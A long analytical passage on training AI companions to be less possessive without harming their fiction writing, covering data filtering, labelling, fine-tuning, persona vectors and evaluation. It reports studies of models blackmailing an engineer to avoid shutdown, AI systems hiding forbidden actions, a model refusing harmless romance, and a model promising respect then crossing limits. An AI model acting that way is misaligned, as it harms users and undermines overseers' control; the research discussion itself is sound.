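| Tuning for engagement or agreement | De Freitas and colleagues, on how people react to clinging | Models that differ only in what the tuning rewards |
| Withdrawn consent | *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, on general assistants | A companion whose own advances the user refuses |

The comparisons in the first two rows need no new training. Anyone with access to an open model could run them with a few thousand short chats and use the results to decide whether the expensive training runs are worth doing.

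## Changing the training data

Data curation means choosing which texts a model learns from and how much each one counts. A developer who wanted a less possessive companion could remove some romance and fan fiction, give it less weight, add texts that show other scripts, or keep everything and label it. The available experiments on these methods mostly cover biology, medicine, insults and harmful requests, so it is unclear how far their results apply to love stories.

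### Removing texts

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a well-known early example, the web collection C4, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4's makers took an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, including "sex". The list originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

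In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out, and some of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A program trained on tweets estimated each page's dialect, and if it mislabeled some crude pages as African American English, the true gap is smaller. Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists at all.

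Filtering with a word list is especially bad for novels. C4's list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If listed words appeared at random, once in every 20,000 words on average, a 1,000-word page would have a 5% chance of containing one, and an 80,000-word novel would have a 98% chance. The list would remove nearly every novel with a sex scene, even if the lovers were considerate, and keep a short story in which a husband reads his wife's letters without her permission.

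Newer filters are more precise. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a word list. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones during the last stage of pretraining. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the dangerous topics but no worse on unrelated tests. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

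Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. This method could remove the burning from "The Winter Treaty", the invented story in which Lord Corin burns his wife's letter, and leave the rest of the book. In one version of the method, the filtered words stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It could then learn that Edda leaves Corin without learning to write his lines.

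These results probably carry over poorly to possessiveness. Text about medicine or virology has a distinctive vocabulary, but a possessive question such as "Who else will be there?" contains no word that would mark it for removal. A model might also learn to act like a jealous lover by combining text about jealousy from advice forums with text about romance from elsewhere. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced unsafe pictures when their training data contained none, apparently by combining harmless elements. The comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that removing possessive text would fully remove the behavior.

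O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. A character description of a possessive mafia boss similarly supplies some of the pattern. Removing examples of possessiveness from the training data might therefore make companions less possessive by default and still let a novelist request a jealous husband, though a model trained on few such characters would probably write a less convincing one.

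### What a consent filter would take with it

Suppose a developer runs a classifier over a million works of fan fiction to find those that present coercion as romance, and 2% of the works match. The classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, which means that it wrongly flags one in 20 of the other works. It removes

0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000 matching works

0.05 × 980,000 = 49,000 other works

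Nearly three quarters of what it removes is not what the developer wanted to remove, because the other works are so much more numerous. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Classifier | Matching works removed | Other works removed | Share of removals that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| False-positive rate of 0.5% | 18,000 | 4,900 | 79% |
| Error rates of a 2022 violence classifier | 15,300 | 115,000 | 12% |

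The last row comes from the fan fiction experiments of Wolska and colleagues. On the larger of their two harder test sets, where a fifth of the stories were violent, their better program had a recall of 77% and a precision of 62%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 12%. A current language model would probably do better, but coercion is probably harder to recognise than violence.

In the original example, the share of matching works falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the developer loses only 5% of everything else. Losing a random 5% might be acceptable, but a classifier makes most of its mistakes on works that resemble its target. Suppose 10,000 of the other works depict coercion critically, as "The Winter Treaty" does. A classifier that flags 60% of those and 4.4% of the rest still has an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The developer would lose most of the stories about getting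 away from a controlling partner and couldn't tell from the overall error rate.

Outside fiction, the same filter could remove survivors' accounts and sex education material. A survivor may quote an abuser's exact words, and a lesson on consent has to describe pressure in order to explain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this dependence on context among the main difficulties of filtering, along with cost and classifier errors.

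In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters, including C4's sexual word list, on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. Their reasons for keeping sentences included practical information, such as health advice, and first-person testimony. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not a general error rate. The result still suggests that the problem Dodge and colleagues described has outlasted C4.

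Instead of using classifiers, a developer could remove every work on AO3 that its author tagged "Dubious Consent". This would take little work, but it may be the worst option, because it would remove the stories whose authors noticed that consent was in doubt and keep those whose authors saw the hero's behavior as devotion.

### Giving texts less weight

Developers already decide how much weight to give each source. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one current model's developers set the proportions of their sources before training starts and record which document each piece of text came from. They can use only part of one source and repeat another several times. With such a system, a developer could easily halve the weight of a romance collection if they knew which documents were romance.

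The earlier example with invented numbers, in which a declaration of love made a possessive reply more likely, gives an idea of the effect. Changing the weights gives roughly these results:

| What the developer changes | Possessive replies after a declaration of love |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% |
| All fiction counts half as much | 8% |
| All fiction counts a tenth as much | 4% |
| Only possessive scenes in fiction count half as much | 6% |

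Halving the weight of possessive scenes has a larger effect than halving the weight of all fiction, and the model loses much less practice in writing stories. It requires a classifier that can find those scenes, but a mistake does less damage than it would if flagged scenes were removed, since a wrongly flagged survivor's story would still count at half weight.

The table is based on the assumption that the model reproduces the proportions in its training text, but post-training can change the proportions in its output, as the thousands of unrequested lighthouse stories showed. No one knows which texts form a model's character traits, either, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* leaves that question for future work. A developer who reduces the weight of romance novels to make a companion less jealous might find that the jealousy came from relationship forums.

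### Adding texts that show other scripts

In the experiments so far, adding good examples has generally worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues found this for text about AI systems.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found the same pattern for harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and gave all of them similar safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which tends to wear such training away, and measured how often the models went along with harmful requests:

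| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of less safe text added | 33.6% |
| Dialogues that refuse harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Harmful passages also labelled | About 8% |

This kind of rewriting could be awkward for fiction. In one case, a language model turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The same treatment would turn Corin's scene into a conversation about controlling husbands. A model might learn more about control from that conversation than from the scene, but it would learn nothing about how to write the scene.

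In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the original text and added comments to it. They wrote a constitution stating the values they wanted and had a language model insert a short first-person reflection based on it into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. If "The Winter Treaty" were annotated this way, the reflection after the letter burns might read: "I wouldn't decide whom someone I love can write to. Edda agrees with him, but she has no safe way to disagree." Corin's lines would stay in the training text, so the model could still learn to write them.

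When given moral dilemmas that its training had not covered, the larger model chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained on ordinary text. A model trained without the harmful documents showed no such improvement. This is probably the most promising result for anyone who wants to change a companion's manner while keeping its fiction.

In smaller models, training on third-person reflections improved adherence to the constitution little more than ordinary training did. If the same is true of relationships, essays on healthy love might change a companion less than comments written in its own voice. The improvement on dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples had the same reflective style as the added text, so a company that fine-tuned the model on romantic chat instead might lose most of the benefit.

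Neither study tested a situation like a user's evening out with friends. Maini and colleagues measured whether models complied with harmful requests. Minder and colleagues had models choose between written options because models of that size often hedged or refused when they answered freely. A rule such as "don't tell the user whom to see" resembles what these models learned. A reproachful tone is subtler, and a companion could choose well in every dilemma about controlling partners and still sound reproachful when a user goes out.

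A romance company would more naturally add gentler love stories, but stories had much less effect than direct documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

### Keeping texts with their labels

Labelling changes what a model can infer from a text. If M is a label and x is the text that follows it, the model learns

P(x | M)

which is the probability of the text given the label. A model that has read "Dubious Consent" above many scenes like Corin's should expect such scenes after that label and fewer of them after "Fluff", a fan fiction tag for light, affectionate stories. A developer could then put a label for considerate romance in the companion's instructions, and a novelist could ask for the other kind.

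Researchers have tried this before. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), they put a marker for toxic or non-toxic text in front of some documents and trained GPT-2 further on them. Some developers of current models also use labels, though for a different purpose. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the developers of the model of that name placed a line above each training text giving its type, such as book or web page, and its language, domain and source. They did this to make training more efficient.

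Detailed labels seem to help more than broad ones. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed labels needed only 60 billion tokens to match the performance it normally reached with 100 billion, while broad labels made no noticeable difference. AO3's free tags are much more detailed than its ratings, so a developer should probably keep tags such as "Corin Is Not The Love Interest" as well as ratings such as "Explicit". But the study measured how fast models learned, which may have little to do with how they behave.

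The evidence on behavior is mixed. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that adds a sentence before each post in the training text, labeling it as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers then prompted the model with "This is a non-toxic post". On one test, its toxicity score was 19 out of 100, compared with 41 for a model trained without the labels. On another, the scores were 30 and 31.

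Maini and colleagues got their lowest rate of harmful answers by scattering a warning marker through harmful passages during pretraining. They also developed a way of generating replies that discards continuations likely to lead to the marker. When they used the marker only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded instead of about 8%. A company that buys a finished model and adds labels later might therefore benefit much less from them.

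Scattering the markers also avoids a problem with AO3's tags. Beam's makers cut long documents into pieces of about 16,000 tokens for pretraining and shuffle the pieces. If they did this to a novel, the tags at the top would stay with the first piece. The burning letter might end up in one piece and Edda's escape in another, with nothing to connect them. To keep the tags with the whole text, a developer would have to repeat them in every piece.

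Missing tags are a further weakness. Suppose that 10% of stories contain a coercive scene and that authors tag 40% of those. Untagged coercive stories are then 6% of all stories, and untagged stories of every kind are 96%. The share of untagged stories with a coercive scene is

0.06 / 0.96 ≈ 6%

so leaving the tag out lowers the model's expectation of coercion only from 10% to about 6%. A companion chat usually carries no tag at all. And because some authors use "Possessive Behavior" to advertise a story, the tag would teach a model to recognise possessiveness without teaching it to disapprove.

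### Whether a model must know coercion to recognise it

A companion trained without examples of coercion could fail to recognize it. It might congratulate a user whose boyfriend has started checking their phone, or fail to detect that a user is threatening it to make it agree. This is the best argument against removing such examples from the training data, and some experiments support it.

Li and colleagues trained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic writing. They also produced more of it, but the researchers could suppress it more easily by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. With weak steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text had a toxicity score of 16, compared with 36 for the model trained only on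 clean text. Above 10%, steering became less effective. Similarly, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than one trained on ordinary text.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though they knew little medicine. They acknowledge that in earlier research on toxic text, filtering made refusals harder to teach. A model may recognize a medical question from a few unfamiliar words, whereas insults and coercion depend on who is speaking and what the other person can safely answer. Coercion seems closer to toxicity in this respect, so the medical result is only limited reassurance.

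The more persuasive reply is that a model could learn about coercion without unlabelled love stories. Court judgments, relationship advice, sex education and survivors' accounts all describe controlling partners and usually call them controlling. Labelled fiction could teach the same lesson. But a crude consent filter removes many of these sources too, so a developer who relies on them needs a way to tell a survivor's account from a romance.

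Non-fiction may also be an incomplete substitute for fiction. It often describes coercion after the victim has recognised it, while a novel can show coercion when it still seems like devotion. A user would most need a companion to notice it at that stage. An experiment could settle much of this by training one model on non-fiction about coercion and another on labelled fiction, then asking both about relationships in which nobody has yet used the word "abuse".

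### Authors who don't want their work used

Many fan fiction writers object to all of these methods except removal. The Organization for Transformative Works says its legal committee has told the US Copyright Office that authors should be able to opt out of AI training. Commenters on that announcement replied that opting out puts the burden on the wrong people. One pointed out that some authors don't know anyone is using their work and others have died, and called for "clear and ethical OPT IN". The same commenter objected that companies were making commercial products from stories fans write without payment, which others called theft.

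These commenters chose to respond to an announcement that worried them, so they may not represent AO3's millions of users. But their objection doesn't depend on how many people share it. An author who never agreed to the use of a story can object whether the model learns good or bad behaviour from it. Labelling may strengthen the objection, since it would also use the warnings that authors wrote to protect their readers.

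Another commenter, defending the organisation's legal chair, recalled the chair's view that an AI trained on fan fiction would have a broader and more contemporary set of ideas than one trained only on works from before 1927. That may well be true, and it makes opting out a practical problem. If the writers who think hardest about consent are also the most likely to withdraw their stories, the remaining fiction could be less careful about consent than the archive as a whole.

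Developers could ask people to contribute love stories and pay them for it, but they might need a great many. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly the length of 50,000 novels, although adding documents only at the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Language models wrote those documents specifically for that training, so a collection of contributed love stories might have to be even larger to have the same effect.

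## Fine-tuning and instructions that leave fiction intact

A company that builds a companion on someone else's finished model can't choose the pretraining text, but it can fine-tune the model and write its instructions. The aim is to change how the companion treats its user while the model can still write a character like Lord Corin, who burns his wife's letter. Either goal is easy to meet alone, because a model that refuses all romance will never act jealous and one that plays any part in any conversation will satisfy most novelists.

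### Narrating, playing and addressing

A model might write "Who else will be there?" while narrating a story, playing a character or addressing the user. It narrates when it writes about characters for a reader, as when a novelist asks for the scene in which Corin questions Edda. It plays when it speaks a character's lines in a scene the user has agreed to, usually while the user plays another character. It addresses the user when it talks to them about their actual life, as the invented companion Rowan does when the user really is about to meet friends.

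The words can be identical, so it helps to ask what would happen if the person gave in. If Edda stays home, nothing changes outside the story. If the user's character cancels a dinner during a scene, the user can still go to their own dinner. But a user who gives in to Rowan has to text their friends that they aren't coming.

With a companion, playing a character is hard to separate from addressing the user, because Rowan is a character even when the conversation is about the user's day. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author, and the assistant to one of the author's characters. On that view, Rowan doesn't have to break character to behave well, and can say "have fun" while remaining a chef who is in love with the user.

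The goal then comes down to two probabilities. If J is a jealous reply,

P(J | the user's real evening out, no request for jealousy) should be low

P(J | a story or scene that calls for a jealous character) should stay high

The model also has to infer whether a message is part of a story, since "I'm going out with friends tonight" could be the first line of a scene. When the conversation doesn't make this clear, an easygoing reply is the safer guess, because a user who wanted a jealous scene only has to send one more message asking for it.

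### Four hard cases

Suppose an adult user has written a companion who is "a possessive mafia boss who hates to share you". He should be jealous in a scene. If the user then writes, "I have to go, my sister's here," he can grumble in character, but he shouldn't try to keep the user from answering the door.

The right response is less clear if the user wants him to be jealous of the real sister too. This is an adult's choice, and some people would enjoy it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers choices that people may regret. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. By that standard, the boss could say he is jealous, since the user can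 hear that and still leave. But agreeing in advance to threats or pleas not to go doesn't make them consensual, because their purpose is to stop the user from changing their mind. The request also has to come from the user, not from a creator who hid it in the description.

A user who says "stop" in the middle of a scene may mean it, or may be speaking for a character whom the villain has cornered. Let p be the probability that the user means it. Pausing is the better choice when

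p × (harm of ignoring a real stop) > (1 − p) × (annoyance of a needless pause)

If ignoring a real stop is 20 times as bad as a needless pause, the model should pause whenever the probability p that the stop is real is above 1/21, or about 5%. Users who want their characters to protest can agree on a different stop word beforehand. After a pause, the companion shouldn't sulk or ask for a reason, since that would put pressure on the user to carry on. If the user explains that only the character was objecting, the scene can resume.

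In a role-play that runs for months, the original agreement goes out of date. Someone who set up a jealous fiancé in March may be telling him about their real job by August without having ended the scene. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest Model Spec has a new section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the current request. Under that rule, a saved note that the user enjoys jealousy in stories would not justify the companion acting jealous about a real job interview. An app could keep story notes, such as "engaged to Rowan", separate from notes about the user, such as "interview on Thursday". It could also ask between scenes whether the user still wants a jealous fiancé.

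Protections for fiction should not extend to sexual content involving minors, whether the model is narrating a story, playing a character or addressing the user. If the user appears to be a minor, the companion should end any romantic or sexual role-play. It should act on fairly weak signs, even though they are often ambiguous (teachers and parents also talk about homework), because continuing with a minor is far more serious than interrupting an adult, who can verify their age and come back. The companion can still help a 15-year-old with an essay on jealousy in *Othello*, or explain why a boyfriend who reads their messages is being controlling.

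### Training on examples and preferences

To train on example dialogues, a company collects situations such as an evening with friends, a goodbye or a refused kiss. It writes a good reply to each, then adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more likely.

If the examples contain only easygoing partners, the model may learn that partners are never jealous, even in fiction. The set should also include explicit requests for jealous characters, with scenes that fulfill them. Asking for insecure code in the training prompts kept that code from making a model malicious. Marks and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting. Likewise, jealous scenes that follow clear requests should do little to make Rowan jealous, though nobody appears to have tested this.

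Training on preferences starts with pairs of replies instead of single good ones. A person or another model picks the better reply in each pair. In a common version of the method, the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is a score that the training infers from the raters' choices. In theory, the tuned model's probability for each reply is proportional to

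old probability × e^(r/β)

where β controls how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behavior. A smaller β allows larger changes.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that 2% of Rowan's replies to an evening out are jealous and the rest are easygoing. Raters pick the jealous reply in 60% of pairs because it sounds more devoted, so its score is about 0.41 higher. If β is 0.5, training raises the jealous share to about 4%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 54%. If raters instead prefer the easygoing reply in 60% of pairs and β is still 0.1, jealousy almost disappears.

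Raters who see one reply at a time may also miss the problem. "I thought tonight was ours" can be charming once and oppressive on the twentieth evening, so raters would need to see how the companion behaves over many conversations. They should judge replies in stories by whether the character is convincing, because a rater who gives Corin's replies low scores out of dislike for him will teach the model to write him badly.

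### Teaching the reasons

Training on stated principles gives the model reasons as well as replies. The best evidence for it comes from Anthropic, where Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it misbehaved:

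| Added training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 conversations in which an AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar conversations with more reasoning about the AI's values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 1% or less |

To produce the conversations with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote its replies, then removed those instructions before training. The model had acted correctly in both sets, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came from how it explained its actions. Choosing examples with a model that predicts people's preferences worked less well than having a language model check that the AI had acted correctly.

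The advice conversations were the most efficient, at about 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the larger set above. They were also the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Their quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

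A company could try the same thing with relationships. A user might ask Rowan, "Should I check my girlfriend's messages?", and Rowan would explain why she is entitled to private conversations. Training on a few thousand such exchanges might make Rowan less possessive towards the user without changing any fiction in the training data. This would be easy to try, but Kutasov and colleagues studied blackmail and sabotage, so their findings may not apply to a companion that reproaches its user.

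They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, skills that a jealous partner lacks. Adding about 12,000 such stories cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Stories had a much smaller effect in the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues. One possible reason is that the Anthropic stories included the character's reasons for each choice, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

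One of their techniques would be a bad choice for companions. Putting an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good behavior made the training more effective, presumably because the model learned to behave well in spite of the instruction. The equivalent for a companion would be training on easygoing replies that follow a "possessive" character description. This would reduce jealousy, but it would also teach the model to ignore character descriptions, so users who asked for a mafia boss would get a polite one.

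### How far the training carries over

The improvements from documents about the constitution lasted through further training with rewards. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits of the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. So if a company trains Rowan only on evenings with friends, Rowan might pass a test about evenings with friends and still sulk about the user's new job.

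On one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then moves away from the character that safety training shaped and falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. This is worrying for companions, which nearly always have names of their own. It is also close to the evidence needed for the argument about fiction, although the stories in question are about dangerous AIs, not jealous lovers.

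But seven months later, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic had applied its newer methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently don't prevent all serious misbehavior.

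The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training had narrow effects, and their better results came from experiments on older models with a limited set of tests. Neither source deals with romance, but together they suggest that a company should expect training on a companion's manners to have narrow effects unless tests on quite different situations show otherwise, and that examples with reasons will probably work better than examples alone.

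A model can also draw different lessons from the same examples, depending on the reasons it has learned. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they first trained on documents about different specifications. Rowan's "have fun" could teach a model that people need friends outside a relationship, or that a companion should approve of whatever the user does. Either lesson would lead to the same reply when a user mentions an evening out, but the replies would be opposite if the user said, "I've decided to stop seeing my friends."

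### Adjusting a trait inside the model

A company can also change a trait while the model is running. To build a persona vector for jealousy, a researcher has the model write many jealous replies and many easygoing ones, records the network's internal activity during each, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activity (jealous) − average activity (easygoing)

During a conversation, a program then replaces the activity h with

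h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. The method needs no retraining, and a company can turn it off.

There is good evidence that such adjustments affect behavior. Marks and colleagues describe work by Templeton and colleagues, who found internal patterns for traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm. Strengthening a pattern made the assistant show the trait. But the same patterns were also active when the model read about people with those traits. If the model uses the same pattern for Rowan's jealousy and Corin's, subtracting it all the time will probably make Corin milder too.

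The program could subtract the vector only when the companion is addressing the user, but it would have to detect this correctly. A wrong guess in the middle of a scene would make a villain suddenly pleasant. A gentler option is to use the vector only to measure how strongly the jealousy pattern is active. If the pattern is strong while the user is talking about their real life, the model writes a new reply. Stories would be unaffected unless the program mistook one for real life.

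Lindsey describes a growing need for this kind of monitoring, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For companions, one vector wouldn't be enough, because a companion can pressure a user without being jealous, for example by cheerfully asking for a kiss five times.

### Instructions and published rules

Instructions are the easiest method to use. A company could write, "Be glad when the user spends time with other people. In a scene the user has set up, play the character as described. If the user wants to stop, end the scene at once." Unlike a fixed adjustment to the model's activity, instructions can distinguish in plain words between playing a character and addressing the user, and the company can revise them the same day. Their weakness is that the model processes them along with everything else in its input, including a character description that may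 be thousands of words long.

It therefore matters which text takes precedence when two conflict. OpenAI ranks the principles in its Model Spec. Root-level rules always apply, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. A companion company could do the same. An adult user's description could override the default rule against jealousy, but no description could override the rules requiring the companion to stop on request and banning sexual content involving minors.

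OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. This version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. KIberblick reports that OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz considers the new version much like the old one in practice but objects to treating passages such as "love humanity" as style.

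Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. In the case of possessiveness, a rule against asking who else will be there is easy to check, but Rowan could obey it and still sound wounded. A description of a partner who is happy for the user to have friends covers both the question and the tone, but it is harder to check whether the model matches it.

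Published rules can also differ from what people can do with a product. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes an earlier version of the Spec in which "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". That version allowed other erotica in suitable contexts. OpenAI has since dropped the "adult mode" that Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* expected in early 2026, and it acknowledges that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

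xAI's and Character.AI's choices are easiest to see in their products. xAI's companion Ani brings fiction into how it addresses its user by acting jealous. The Character.AI filters that users complained about remove harmless material from role-play.

### When models refuse harmless romance

Models have sometimes refused romance that contains nothing sexual. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared four models in April and May 2025, using 20 prompts at four levels of explicitness. At the mildest level, the user asked the model to play a girlfriend called Amy and say how she would make a sunset feel special. Lai scored each reply from 0 for a complete refusal to 4 for direct or strongly implied sexual activity.

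Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 prompts, including one about planning a romantic date. GPT-4o described a sunset but grew more reserved as the requests became more explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the milder prompts and refused the five most graphic ones. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent. On one mildly suggestive prompt, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek each scored 4.

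These results show how much a user's experience depended on the choice of model, but they are weaker evidence about fiction. The prompts asked for a girlfriend to talk to, not for a story about one, and Claude's refusals offered help with other creative writing, so a novelist might have got a love scene from the same model. All four models are now old. The scoring also has at least one inconsistency, since Lai quotes a DeepSeek reply as an example of explicit engagement but gives it a 1, the score for politely declining.

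In several replies, DeepSeek also promised to keep things respectful and then described intimate touching anyway, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Lai worries that such replies teach users, especially young ones, that stated boundaries are negotiable. A companion's promise to respect the user's limits is therefore no evidence of good conduct, and a test has to look at what the companion does next.

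### Measuring conduct and fiction together

A company that measures only jealousy will be tempted to suppress romance altogether, and one that measures only refusals will be tempted to allow anything. A paired measure would report both for the same model. The figures in this example are invented:

| Version of the model | Unrequested possessiveness or pressure | Requested jealous characters that readers find convincing | Legitimate fiction requests refused |
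|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 11% | 80% | 2% |
| Refuses most romance | 1% | 25% | 65% |
| Jealousy vector subtracted everywhere | 2% | 35% | 2% |
| Trained to tell real life from scenes | 2% | 78% | 3% |

The last three versions would look about equally good on the first column alone. The original model and the one with the vector subtracted would look best on the refusal column alone, although the latter can no longer write a convincing jealous husband. The columns should stay separate because good fiction would offset pressure on users in a combined score.

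For the first column, the tester could reuse the conversations from the test proposed earlier and add some much longer ones. Many chats are needed to rule out rare behavior. If none of n independent chats contains a possessive reply, the rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence, so 300 such chats would show only that the rate is probably under 1%.

The other two columns need requests from adults for narrated stories and for played scenes, including some in which one character coerces another. Readers who know the genre would compare the scenes with ones from the unmodified model, without knowing which model wrote which. They should also look for partial refusals, where the model doesn't openly decline but still fails to write what the novelist asked for. For example, a villain might apologise after every threat, or a scene might end with a lecture on healthy relationships.

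To check whether the model can tell the situations apart, the tester could use the same evening out in a story, an agreed scene and a real conversation. The model's replies should show different amounts of jealousy in each. Because of what Kutasov and colleagues found, the company should keep the test situations out of its training data, and the tester should test the companion under several names.

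Researchers have already built similar tests for other purposes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a new benchmark for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which overlaps with the first column. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is closer to the paired design. The researchers had AI agents devise extra training for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and judged the methods on how well they fixed the failure and how much general ability the model kept. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, also worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against, and largely preserved general ability.

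That is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a companion less possessive without ruining the model. But scores for general ability are a poor substitute for the fiction columns. A model could keep all its scores in mathematics and coding and still turn a possessive character like Lord Corin into a considerate one.
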